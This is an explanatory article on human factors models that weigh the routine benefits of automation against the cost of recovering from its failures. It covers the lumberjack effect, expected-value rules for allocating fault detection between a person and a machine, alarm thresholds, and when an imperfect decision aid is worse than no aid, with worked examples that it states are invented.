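# Quantitative models that weigh the routine benefits of automation against the cost of recovering from its failures

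## What is being weighed when a task is automated?

Automation is the use of machines, now mostly software, to do work that a person would otherwise do, such as watching an instrument, diagnosing a fault, choosing a course or moving a control. It usually makes the work faster, more accurate and less tiring. But it occasionally fails, and the person who has to step in often does so late or badly, sometimes worse than someone who had been doing the job by hand all along. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have documented both the benefits and these problems for decades. Some have built quantitative models to estimate how much a design gains while it works, how much it loses when it fails, and which of two designs is better overall.

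Astronauts on the International Space Station, for example, use robotic arms for repairs and assembly. Sebok, Wickens and Gacy (2011), in *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction*, explain that the work is hard because there are few cameras and lights, the arm often moves in a direction that matches neither the picture on the screen nor the direction the astronaut's hand pushes, and there are many surfaces to hit. A collision can damage expensive equipment, spoil the mission or put lives at risk.

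*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, by the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021), compares three ways of flying such an arm. An operator flying by hand receives the target's coordinates and steers there while piecing together three camera views. With a guidance line, the software draws the recommended path in orange and the operator steers along it. With an autopilot, the software flies the arm along that same path while the operator watches. In routine operation, the operator has less to do with the guidance line than when flying by hand, and less still with the autopilot, and each step also improves speed and accuracy.

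If the coordinates are wrong and the path they define runs into a table, the error affects all three operators, even the one flying by hand, who is heading for the wrong place. But that operator has to watch the arm and its surroundings in order to move it. The operator following the orange line is shown a bad path, but the arm still moves only when steered by hand. The autopilot drives the arm into the table unless somebody notices and stops it. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) staged such failures with 36 participants on a simulated arm. The later the stage of the task they automated, the better participants performed when the automation worked and the more their performance suffered when it failed.

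Five quantities are weighed when a task is automated. Routine performance is how well person and machine do together while the automation works correctly. For the arm, that means tracking error and minutes per move. Workload is the task's mental and physical demand on the person. A lower workload normally counts as a benefit because it frees attention for other jobs, but that attention is then no longer on the arm. The probability of failure is the share of occasions on which the automation gives a wrong result or none. Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* defines reliability as one minus that share. It counts as failures broken hardware, faulty software, and automation that does something its user did not expect.

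The failure response is how quickly and how well the person notices, diagnoses and corrects the failure. The last factor is the cost of an unrecovered failure, which is the damage done when the correction comes too late or never. Wrong coordinates do almost no damage if the operator spots them within two seconds, so the total damage from a design depends on how often people correct its failures in time as well as on how often it fails.

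### Degree of automation

The three ways of flying the arm differ in their degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens published a scheme in 2000 that divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Sebok and colleagues applied the scheme to the arm. Software might help the operator gather information by highlighting the most useful camera view, analyse it by extrapolating the arm's path and diagnosing a coming collision, and decide by recommending which three views to put on the screens. It might also act by moving the arm to a point the operator has picked. The machine can have more or less authority within any stage: a decision aid can offer several options, suggest one, or go ahead unless the person vetoes it. The degree of automation rises when the machine takes over later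 stages or gains authority within a stage. It is only a ranking, though, and nobody has a scale for comparing a machine that analyses with full authority to one that decides with very little.

The lumberjack effect is the pattern in which a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens the response to failures. Wickens sums it up with a lumberjack's image: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The evidence Wickens gives is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of experiments that varied the degree of automation. The trade-off is awkward to model because the same design decision produces both the gain and the loss. For example, taking the steering away from the operator makes an autopilot accurate but also leaves the operator less aware of what is happening.

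It is debatable how closely the routine benefits of automation are tied to the costs of its failures. Wickens thinks designers can reduce those costs through transparency, meaning displays or training that make clear what the automation is doing and why. Of 15 studies of transparency that Wickens cites, 12 found that it reduced the costs of automation failure and none found that it increased them. So the lumberjack effect is better understood as a strong tendency of designs that give users little information about what the automation is doing than as a law about all automation.

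### Why people recover badly

Someone who can fly the arm well by hand may still fail to recover it when an autopilot goes wrong. Human factors researchers usually give three reasons for this. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, already included all three.

The operator may not notice that the automation has failed. Complacency means checking an automated process too little because it has worked well so far. Bainbridge treats it as a limit of human attention rather than a fault in the operator. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Adding an alarm does not remove the problem, because somebody then has to notice when the alarm has failed. In the robotic-arm experiment that Wickens describes, the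 hazard warning failed on the same run as the coordinates. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that no trend shows on the instruments until the process is beyond control.

An operator who notices that something is wrong still has to work out what it is. That takes situation awareness, which is knowledge of what the system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. People build this knowledge largely by acting. Wickens cites the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have merely watched. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who gets the arm back with seconds to spare has no time for this, and much automation shows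 little of how it reaches its decisions. Poor situation awareness is the most popular of the three explanations, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. Wickens grants that situation awareness falls only weakly, though significantly, as the degree of automation rises, and that the correlation between its loss and poor recovery does not establish a cause.

Manual skills such as flying also fade without use, and timing and fine control suffer most. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. A rusty operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. By the time the operator takes over, something has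 already gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual when the operator is out of practice.

The three causes work on different timescales. Complacency can set in over an afternoon of faultless runs. Skill takes far longer to decay, and a study in which participants train for several hours and then meet a failure can hardly measure that decay. Laboratory figures for the failure response therefore probably leave out part of the damage that long use does. The count of routine benefits is also incomplete, because some of the labour that automation saves has to go into keeping operators able to take over from it. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

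### The first failure

All of this is worst at the first failure a person meets after a period of correct operation, when nothing in their experience suggests that it is coming. People respond more slowly to less probable events and may miss very improbable ones altogether. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 studies of unexpected events in realistic flight simulators, such as another aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the panel. Pilots missed 48% of the events that came as a complete surprise and 29% of those that followed an earlier one.

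The gap is large, but it came entirely from events outside the window, where the miss rates were 50% for complete surprises and 23% otherwise. For events inside the cockpit, the miss rate was 41% in both cases, which the researchers had not expected. More of the complete-surprise studies also used a display that draws the pilot's eyes down into the cockpit, so the display accounts for some of the 50%. Many of the events were not automation failures, so the figures support only a general point about surprise. That point ought to apply to a person watching an autopilot, but these studies did not test it there.

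Researchers in this field use the term "black swan" for a rare automation failure that the operator does not expect at all. Wickens points out that a failure may occur on 0.1% of occasions across all users and still never have happened to the typical individual, who has only seen the automation work perfectly. Making automation more reliable makes failures rarer, but it also makes each remaining failure more surprising and so harder to catch. If a model lowers the failure rate but keeps the chance of catching a failure fixed, its estimate for the more reliable design will be too favorable. Wickens suggests letting people experience a failure in training, before they face one on the job.

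### Putting a value on the trade

The basic rule goes back to Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It compares the benefit of the automation while it works with the expected cost of its failures, which is the true cost of a failure multiplied by its probability. The rule is based on expected value, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

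Some invented figures for the arm will do as an illustration. Say the autopilot saves ten minutes on a good run and the guidance line saves six. A collision costs the equivalent of 1,000 minutes, and a collision averted costs nothing. When the guidance is wrong, operators fail to prevent the collision half the time with the autopilot and one time in five with the line, so that a failure costs 500 minutes on average with the autopilot and 200 with the line. If the guidance is wrong on one run in a hundred, the expected values per run are:

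- Autopilot: (0.99 × 10) − (0.01 × 500) = 4.9 minutes gained
- Guidance line: (0.99 × 6) − (0.01 × 200) = 3.9 minutes gained

The autopilot has the higher expected value, even though its failures lose two and a half times as much time. If the guidance is wrong on two runs in a hundred, however, the autopilot loses 0.2 minutes a run while the line still gains 1.9. The two designs break even, with the same expected value, when the probability of wrong guidance is about 1.3%. An operator would not notice such a small difference in the error rate, and the designer probably wouldn't either until the arm had flown a great many runs.

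### Predicting behaviour and choosing a design

That sum combines measurable facts about behaviour, such as how often operators catch a bad path, with valuations, such as treating a collision as equivalent to 1,000 minutes of crew time. Models in this field tend to deal mainly with one kind of input or the other.

A predictive model estimates what people will do. N-SEEV, which Wickens and colleagues applied to the cockpit, predicts whether and when a person notices a visual event. It uses the event's salience, the effort of looking there, how much the person expects something to happen, and the value of seeing it. Researchers can check the predicted delay or miss rate against real people. In *MIDAS-FAST*, a poster on a NASA-funded tool for the robotic arm, Sebok, Wickens and colleagues describe the test as whether the model accurately predicts what humans will do, including when the automation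 fails.

A choice model ranks designs. Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion, for example, is used to choose whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The analyst supplies each one's miss and false-alarm rates, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. No experiment can refute the criterion in the way that a surprising miss rate refutes N-SEEV, because the verdict follows from the inputs by arithmetic. The criterion can still mislead if the miss rates are guesses, or if the costs reflect the values of someone other than the people who will bear them. Two analysts who agree on every probability can use it correctly and reach opposite verdicts because one of them considers a collision worse. Sebok and colleagues planned to separate prediction from valuation in their tool for the arm. The software would predict time, reliability and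 workload, and the user would define what counted as the best situation.

Choosing a stage of automation requires more than predicting how people will perform with it, though this is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues concluded from their experiment that a medium stage seems preferable for the arm, because it gives enough support on routine runs and helps to avoid catastrophe on the others. They may well be right, but the experimenters scheduled the failures, so the experiment could not measure how often real coordinates are wrong or how serious a real collision would be. With the invented figures above, the same behaviour makes the autopilot the better choice if errors occur in one run in a hundred, but the guidance line is better if they occur in two.

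## How does an expected-value rule choose between a person and a machine?

Designers used to divide work between people and machines using lists. In the best known, Fitts (1951) credits people with judgment and improvisation, and machines with speed, force and repetition. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the strategy behind the list, comparison allocation, as giving each function to the more capable agent. Critics objected that the list is too general and contains no numbers. A designer can learn from it that people are good at detecting faint signals, but not whether a particular operator should watch a particular motor.

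Sheridan and Parasuraman replace the list with a calculation for one kind of task, detecting equipment failures. On each occasion the equipment is either sound or faulty, and the detector, a person or a machine, either raises an alarm or stays quiet. An alarm is a hit if there is a fault and a false alarm if there is none. Silence is a miss if there is a fault and a correct rejection if there is none. If the detector is a machine, its own failures are its misses and false alarms.

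### Deriving the rule

Let p be the prior probability of a fault, its probability before anyone has looked. Each detector has a miss rate m, the share of faults it misses, and a false-alarm rate f, the share of fault-free occasions on which it raises an alarm. The payoff is H for a hit, −M for a miss, R for a correct rejection and −F for a false alarm. These four payoffs and p are the same whichever detector the designer chooses.

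A fault is present with probability p, and the detector catches it with probability 1 − m. The same reasoning covers the sound occasions, so the expected value of a detector is:

EV = p[(1 − m)H − mM] + (1 − p)[(1 − f)R − fF]

Multiplying out and regrouping gives:

EV = pH + (1 − p)R − pm(H + M) − (1 − p)f(R + F)

The first two terms are what a perfect detector would earn. They are the same for person and machine, so they cancel when one expected value is subtracted from the other. The machine is therefore the better choice when:

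p × [m(person) − m(machine)] × (H + M) > (1 − p) × [f(machine) − f(person)] × (R + F)

The left side is the gain from the machine missing fewer faults, and the right side is the loss from it raising more false alarms. If the machine misses more faults and raises fewer false alarms, both sides are negative and the inequality still applies.

The rule uses the values only as two sums. H + M is the stake on a miss, meaning how much better it is to catch a fault than to miss it, and R + F is the stake on a false alarm. An analyst can easily count the same loss twice. If a missed fault wrecks a $1 million motor, the analyst might enter $1 million as the cost of a miss and another $1 million as the value of a hit, for the motor saved. That would make the stake $2 million, but the two outcomes differ by only one motor, so the stake should be $1 million.

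### A worked example

Suppose that before each move of the robotic arm, either the operator or software must judge whether a joint motor is about to seize. In this invented example, the motor is faulty before one move in 1,000. The operator misses 10% of faults and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when the motor is sound. The software misses 2% of faults but raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the motor is sound.

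Over 100,000 moves there will be about 100 faults. The operator misses ten and the software misses two, so the software catches eight more. On the other 99,900 moves the motor is sound, and the operator raises 999 false alarms while the software raises 4,995. The software therefore raises 3,996 more false alarms, or about 500 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if the stake on a miss is more than about 500 times the stake on a false alarm.

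If a false alarm takes ten minutes to inspect, the software is worth using only when a miss takes up at least 5,000 minutes (about 83 hours) of crew time. With the earlier figure of 1,000 minutes for a collision, errors take up an average of 0.20 minutes per move with the operator and 0.52 with the software. The operator is therefore the better choice, despite missing five times as many faults.

The answer depends heavily on p. With these error rates, the ratio of the two stakes at which the detectors break even is (1 − p)/2p:

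| Prior probability of a fault | Break-even ratio of stakes | Better choice if a miss matters 100 times as much as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4.5 | Software |
| 1 in 100 | 49.5 | Software |
| 1 in 1,000 | 499.5 | Operator |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,999.5 | Operator |

When faults are rare, making them ten times rarer has almost exactly the same effect as reducing the stake on a miss tenfold, because the rule multiplies p by that stake. An analyst whose estimates of both are off by a factor of ten can therefore still reach the right answer if the errors cancel, but will be badly wrong if they don't.

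This is a problem in practice because people are poor judges of very small probabilities. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) review the research on such judgments in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* and note that people tend to treat 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million as the same. In the motor example, the break-even ratio is about 50,000 at the first probability and 50 million at the second. People also often neglect base rates (the p in the formula). They compare two numbers much better when one is no more than 1,000 times the other. It may therefore help to ask an experienced operator how many needless inspections would be worth making to catch one more bad motor, at least where the break-even answer is in the hundreds.

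### The threshold matters too

Sheridan and Parasuraman's method resembles signal detection theory, the standard account of how an observer separates a signal from noise. In that theory, a detector collects evidence, such as motor temperature, and raises an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A detector's error rates therefore depend on where its threshold is set, and the example uses only one of the possible pairs.

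The verdict for the operator is therefore less secure than it looks. The theory usually assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for sound motors and one for faulty ones. Under that assumption, if the software's threshold were raised until its false-alarm rate matched the operator's 1%, it would miss about 8.5% of faults, against the operator's 10%. The software would then be the better choice whatever the stakes and however common the fault. The operator won the original comparison only because the software's threshold was too low for a fault this rare. It makes sense to use the rule to set the machine's threshold before using it to choose between the machine and a person.

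*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an experiment that used two settings of an automated aid for spotting mines. The stricter setting gave false alarms on 12% of the trials without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. The looser setting gave 24% false alarms and 10% misses. Half the trials had a mine, so both settings were right on 83% of trials. At that rate of mines, the looser setting is better whenever a miss matters more than a false alarm, because it lowers the miss rate by 12 percentage points and raises the false alarm rate by the same amount.

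Real mines are presumably much rarer. If there were a mine on one occasion in 100, the same detector would be right about 88% of the time at the stricter setting and about 76% at the looser one. The looser setting would be worth using only if a miss mattered more than 99 times as much as a false alarm. An analyst therefore cannot put a reliability figure from a laboratory with a 50% fault rate directly into the rule, and needs separate rates for misses and false alarms.

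### Extreme cases

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss limiting cases of the method, and several extremes follow directly from the inequality. If one detector has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, it is the better choice whatever the prior and the costs, so neither needs to be estimated. If both have the same false-alarm rate, the one with fewer misses is better, even if faults are extremely rare. As p approaches zero with the stakes fixed, the choice depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rates.

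A case close to this last one occurs in computer security. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* discusses a method of detecting attacks that, according to its developers, gives no false alarms. They had no estimate of its detection rate, so the evaluation assumed that it covers 60% of attack attempts and catches half of those, or 30% overall. An imaginary analyst might catch 90% of attacks but give false alarms on 1% of harmless events. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, the analyst is the better choice only when a miss matters more than about 17 times as much as a false alarm. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, the figure is nearly 1,700. The developers advised against using the method as a sole defense and recommended combining it with others, an option that a choice between two detectors leaves out.

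The rule also leaves out the option of having no detector, which can be entered into the inequality as a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. For the motor that is faulty one time in 1,000, the operator's checks are worth having only if a miss matters more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm. Below that ratio, it is better to let the occasional motor seize. The opposite policy, inspecting the motor before every move, beats the software once the ratio passes about 47,000, so the choice between operator and software matters only between these two ratios.

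### Criteria other than expected value

Decision theory offers many alternatives to the expected-value rule, and they can reverse its choice. Sheridan and Parasuraman consider some of them. A designer might cap the miss rate at, say, 5% and then pick the detector with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the cap. In the motor example, the designer would pick the software, whatever the prior and the stakes. This approach suits cases where a miss could kill somebody and no one is willing to put a price on a death, though choosing 5% rather than 15% implicitly sets one.

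A designer who doesn't know how common faults are might use a minimax rule, assuming the worst prior for each detector and choosing the one with the smaller expected loss. The worst case for the operator is that every motor is faulty. On that basis, the software is the better choice whenever a miss is more than half as bad as a false alarm, whereas the expected-value rule required a miss to be 500 times as bad. The thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand only because minimax ignores the fact that faults are rare. Minimax is hard to defend if maintenance records are available, and easier to defend if the equipment is new. Other criteria are based only on the worst few percent of outcomes.

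### Error rates that do not stay put

The derivation treats m and f as fixed properties of the detector, which is doubtful for people even when they work alone. People tend to miss rare events, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect, so a miss rate measured with a fault on every tenth trial will be too low for a job with a fault on every thousandth. The miss rate also depends on what people believe about their own performance. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misleading feedback was enough to reduce the effect in a search for cancers.

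Inagaki points out that an operator who is better than the machine at the start of a shift may not be better after many hours, or under time pressure. If the operator in the motor example missed 40% of faults late in the day, the break-even ratio would fall from about 500 to 105. Inagaki concludes that designers should decide who does what *and when*, and favours adaptive automation, which moves a function between person and machine as conditions change. A designer can apply the expected-value rule separately to the first hour and the eighth, but only with error rates for both. Sheridan remarked in 2002 that the context-dependent data needed for using Fitts's list are mostly unavailable, and the expected-value rule requires at least as much of such data.

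Machines' error rates also change over time. Tan et al. describe "silent reliability degradation", in which an automated system gets worse without any sign that its state has changed, so the operator has to infer the decline from scattered errors. An analyst using last year's error rates would have the same difficulty detecting it.

### When the person supervises the machine

A more basic objection is that the person and the machine are seldom alternatives to each other. Sheridan and Nadler say the root problem in thinking about automation is the assumption that it simply replaces people and so removes their errors. People remain as supervisors who plan the work, program the machine, monitor it and step in when it fails. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement for machine-learning aids, where the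 algorithm suggests a decision and the user makes the final one.

The basic criterion takes the two sets of error rates as separate inputs. Sheridan and Parasuraman do say that the method can also compare different modes of automation, and a supervised machine can be treated as one more mode with error rates of its own. Returning to the motor, suppose for the moment that operator and software make their errors independently. They could work together in two simple ways, by stopping the arm only when both detect a fault or by stopping it when either does:

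| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Best when a miss matters this many times as much as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10% | 1% | Never |
| Software alone | 2% | 5% | About 505 to 527 |
| Stop only if both detect a fault | 11.8% | 0.05% | Below about 505 |
| Stop if either detects a fault | 0.2% | 5.95% | Above about 527 |

In the two-way comparison, the operator was the right choice at any ratio below 500. When the combinations are included, the operator alone is never the best choice, and the software alone is best only in a narrow range. A designer can therefore apply the basic rule correctly and still choose the wrong system. Sheridan seems to have reached a similar view. According to Inagaki, Sheridan drew on earlier work by Jordan to argue in 2002 for dropping the comparison of human with machine but keeping the facts about what each does best, because the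 two are complementary.

The independence in that table is the weak point. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to do without it. In this model a machine classifies an object as a target or as noise, and a person then decides whether to engage it. The person has one pair of hit and false-alarm rates for the cases the machine calls targets and another pair for those it calls noise. The chance that the pair catches a real fault is then:

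(1 − m(machine)) × a + m(machine) × b

Here a is the chance that the person acts on a fault when the machine has raised an alarm, and b is the chance that they do so when it has not. With independent errors in the "either" arrangement, the operator catches 90% of what the software misses, so b is 0.9. If the operator has grown complacent, b might be 0.2. The pair then misses 1.6% of faults instead of 0.2%, so the operator adds very little.

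Experiments on cancer detection bear out the worry. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people raised more false alarms when the computer gave incorrect cues than when it gave none. They also missed fewer cancers when the computer presented its cues in a "confirm" mode (21%) than in an "interactive" mode (32%), with no difference in false alarms. The two modes were tested in separate experiments, so some of the gap may have other causes. Even so, a single figure for the person's miss rate would hide this 11-point gap, which is larger than the difference in miss rate between operator and software in the motor example.

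The dependence also changes how a designer should set the machine's threshold. *Systems with Human Monitors* models the person and an automated monitor as one detection system, in which both receive noisy, partly correlated evidence. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the automated monitor the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. In the paper's analysis, this threshold was not the best for the pair, whose performance was very sensitive to how the machine's threshold interacted with the person's monitoring strategy. The earlier advice to tune the machine before comparing it therefore applies to a machine that will work alone.

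An operator who hears an alarm faces a second expected-value problem, in which the alarm is part of the evidence. In the motor example, only 98 of the software's 5,093 alarms per 100,000 moves are real, about one in 52, so the operator has good reason to check before doing anything expensive. In other cases, the operator should act without checking. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) works through a case in which an alert tells a control-room operator that a milk container is empty. The operator can start the cleaning process or inspect the container first. A needless inspection costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the operator also thinks the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997, so inspecting has an expected cost of about 750 shekels and cleaning has an expected cost of less than one. Cleaning is the better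 choice even when the operator disagrees with the alert, because the alert is much more accurate than the operator. An operator who acts optimally therefore has no influence on the outcome, despite being formally in charge.

A later model by Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, includes the person's response. In their example, a car's computer detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and that the driver has not reacted. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer correctly judges both the traffic and the driver. A warning works only if the driver also responds, so the probability of those correct judgments must be multiplied by the probability of a response. Automatic braking is therefore always at least as likely to prevent the accident. When the road is safe,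 the computer is equally likely to intervene needlessly in either mode.

The 2000 rule would clearly favor automatic braking here, since it has fewer misses and equal false alarms, but the rule assumes that a false alarm costs the same in both modes. Inagaki and Sheridan note that the costs differ, because a needless warning mainly erodes the driver's trust, while needless emergency braking may get the car hit from behind. In an invented example, automatic braking prevents 95% of accidents and drivers respond to 80% of warnings, so warnings prevent 76%. The danger is real on one occasion in 1,000, and the computer intervenes needlessly on 1% of safe occasions. Automatic braking is then the better choice only if an accident costs more than about 53 times the extra cost of needless braking over a needless warning.

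The driver's response also depends on the computer's threshold. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce false alarms by waiting as long as possible to collect more information. Automatic braking can use that extra time, but a driver who is warned later has less time to react. Waiting can therefore lower the false-alarm rate but raise the combined miss rate of the driver and computer, even if the computer itself becomes more accurate.

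## When is an imperfect aid worse than no aid?

People sometimes do worse with an aid than without one, although in principle an aid that takes no time or effort to use should never make things worse, because the person can ignore it. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, state the principle more exactly by saying that extra information is always worth having if the person gives it the right weight. In practice, people may trust an aid too much, or dealing with it may take time and attention that the job needs. Each problem has a break-even model. The first estimates how reliable an aid has to be, and the second estimates how much extra work it can add before it stops being worthwhile.

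### A break-even reliability

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) collected 20 studies of diagnostic aids, such as alarms for engine faults. The studies gave them 35 data points, each pairing an aid's reliability with how much performance changed compared with people working without the aid. They fitted a regression line to these points, and it crossed zero change at a reliability of about 0.70. Below that, people did worse on average with the aid than without it.

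An imperfect aid is worse than no aid if people perform worse with it than without it. An aid that is right 93% of the time is therefore better than no aid if it raises its user's accuracy from 84% to 90%, even though the aid alone would have been more accurate. People need less help with easy tasks, so an aid that is worth having for a hard task can be harmful for an easy one, even if it is equally reliable on both.

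The figure of 0.70 is therefore only a rough guide. The line runs through results from many different tasks, and some of the 35 points come from the same study, so they are not all independent. In the same year, Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 0.75 in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*.

An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how much the break-even point can move. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone while watching gauges for system failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. Two more groups had alarms that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other prone to misses. When the pilots were busy inspecting a target, they detected these shares of the failures:

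| Aid | Failures detected | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect alarm | 100% | 4.8 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s |
| 60% reliable, mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s |

When the pilots were less busy, every group caught every failure, and both imperfect alarms cut the response time from about seven seconds to about three. So the same alarm was better than no alarm at one point in the flight and much worse at another. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 92% and 42% is very large.

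It may seem odd that a person can do worse with an aid that is more accurate than they are. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, show how with simple arithmetic. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time and the person, working alone, 60%. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, without being able to tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the person has less time left to solve the problem and gets only 40% right. The result is:

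(0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.55

The person and the aid together do worse than either would alone. With these figures, the aid would have to be 80% reliable to match the unaided person. If rejecting advice were less disruptive and left the person 50% accurate, the break-even reliability would be 70%. If rejecting advice did not reduce accuracy at all, 60% would be enough. The break-even point depends on how accurate people are without the aid and how much accuracy they lose by stopping to consider it, so 0.70 has no special significance.

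The value of an imperfect aid also depends on whether users can tell when it is wrong. If a person accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the pair's accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than the person does alone but below the 70% they would get by accepting all the advice. Lehner and colleagues recommend teaching users where an aid tends to fail, and cite an earlier experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of an expert system greatly improved performance.

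### Why people keep using a poor aid

People rely less on an aid as its reliability falls, but according to Wickens and Colcombe they may keep relying on it below the threshold where they would do better to ignore it. The usual explanation is that this saves effort. A pilot with three tasks can leave one to an unreliable alarm and free some attention for the others, even if performance on the alarmed task suffers.

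*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments that fit this explanation. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs shown for about three-quarters of a second. Before answering, they saw the verdict of an aid that was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate, and they knew which. They made errors on 27% of the trials where the aid was wrong and on 13% of those where it was right. The aid's reliability made no apparent difference to this pattern, which suggests that they trusted the aid too much. The gap alone does not prove this, since anyone who gives advice any weight will err more often when the advice is wrong.

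In related experiments, participants saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or for the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues think the order matters, because advice that comes first saves the work of deciding. But the first set of experiments measured how people answered, while the second measured whose answers they chose to be paid for, so the order may not explain the whole reversal.

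### Two aids with the same reliability

As the two settings of the mine detector showed, equally reliable aids can differ in value when misses and false alarms have different costs. The costs can also decide whether an aid beats an unaided operator. Suppose the crew of the robotic arm checks 1,000 joints, of which 100 are faulty, and acts on whatever the chosen detector reports. These figures are invented:

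| Detector | Misses | False alarms | Correct | Minutes lost if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm 10 | Minutes lost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 30 | 30 | 94% | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| Aid with a low threshold | 10 | 90 | 90% | 1,900 | 9,100 |
| Aid with a high threshold | 90 | 10 | 90% | 9,100 | 1,900 |
| Aid that is switched off | 100 | 0 | 90% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

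Both working aids are less reliable than the operator, yet each does better than the operator under one set of costs and much worse under the other. Reliability can also be misleading, as the dead alarm in the last row shows. It misses every fault but is right whenever nothing is wrong, so it would be 99.9% reliable if only one joint in 1,000 were faulty.

Reliability is also a poor guide to whether a particular alarm is real. The motor software in the previous section is right about 95% of the time, but only one in 52 of its alarms is real. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a newer meta-analysis of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, therefore analysed alarms and silences separately. People stopped checking alarms and started following them blindly when about 70% of the alarms were true. For silences, the switch came at about 60%.

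Schuler notes that this is close to the crossover found by Wickens and Dixon and concludes that people check about when they should. That conclusion seems too generous, because the older figure relates overall reliability to how well people perform, while the newer one relates the share of alarms that are true to what people choose to do. The data on checking also come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences. There is firmer evidence that people follow alarms more, and check them less, as the share of true alarms rises.

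False alarms and misses also affect people differently. In the drone experiment, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges when it sounded. Pilots whose alarm was prone to misses looked within four seconds, but they spent more of the time between alarms watching the gauges for failures it might miss. False alarms harmed performance more in that experiment. Wickens and Colcombe found nearly the opposite with a display that warned student pilots of approaching aircraft. They tested two versions of the warning that were each right for 60 of 80 aircraft. One made equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and the other made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots using the second version judged conflicts more accurately and did better at their main task, tracking.

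The tasks may account for the difference. An approaching aircraft becomes easier to judge the longer the pilot waits, so responding slowly to a doubtful warning can be a good choice. The drone's failures lasted only 30 seconds, so a pilot who took too long missed them.

### Setting the aid for the team

In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Sorkin and Woods found that an alarm threshold tuned for the machine alone may not suit the team of machine and person. This makes sense because a person who checks alarms reduces the harm from false alarms but not from misses. A false alarm that would have triggered a costly inspection now leads only to a quick look, but a miss still prompts no one to look.

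The motor software can illustrate this, with its original setting (2% misses and 5% false alarms) and the stricter one (8.5% and 1%). One motor in 1,000 is faulty, as before. Let a miss cost 2,000 minutes, a needless inspection ten minutes, and a quick look by the operator one minute, and assume for now that the quick look always gives the right answer. The losses over 100,000 moves are:

| Setting | Software alone | Operator looks at each alarm first |
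|---|---|---|
| Strict | About 27,000 minutes | About 18,100 minutes |
| Original | About 54,000 minutes | About 9,100 minutes |

Although the strict setting is twice as good for the software alone, it is half as good for the team. But the original setting gives the operator 5,093 alarms to check instead of about 1,090, and only 98 of them are real. If that makes the operator careless enough to dismiss five of the real ones, the original setting loses its advantage. This is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an alarm that has often been wrong.

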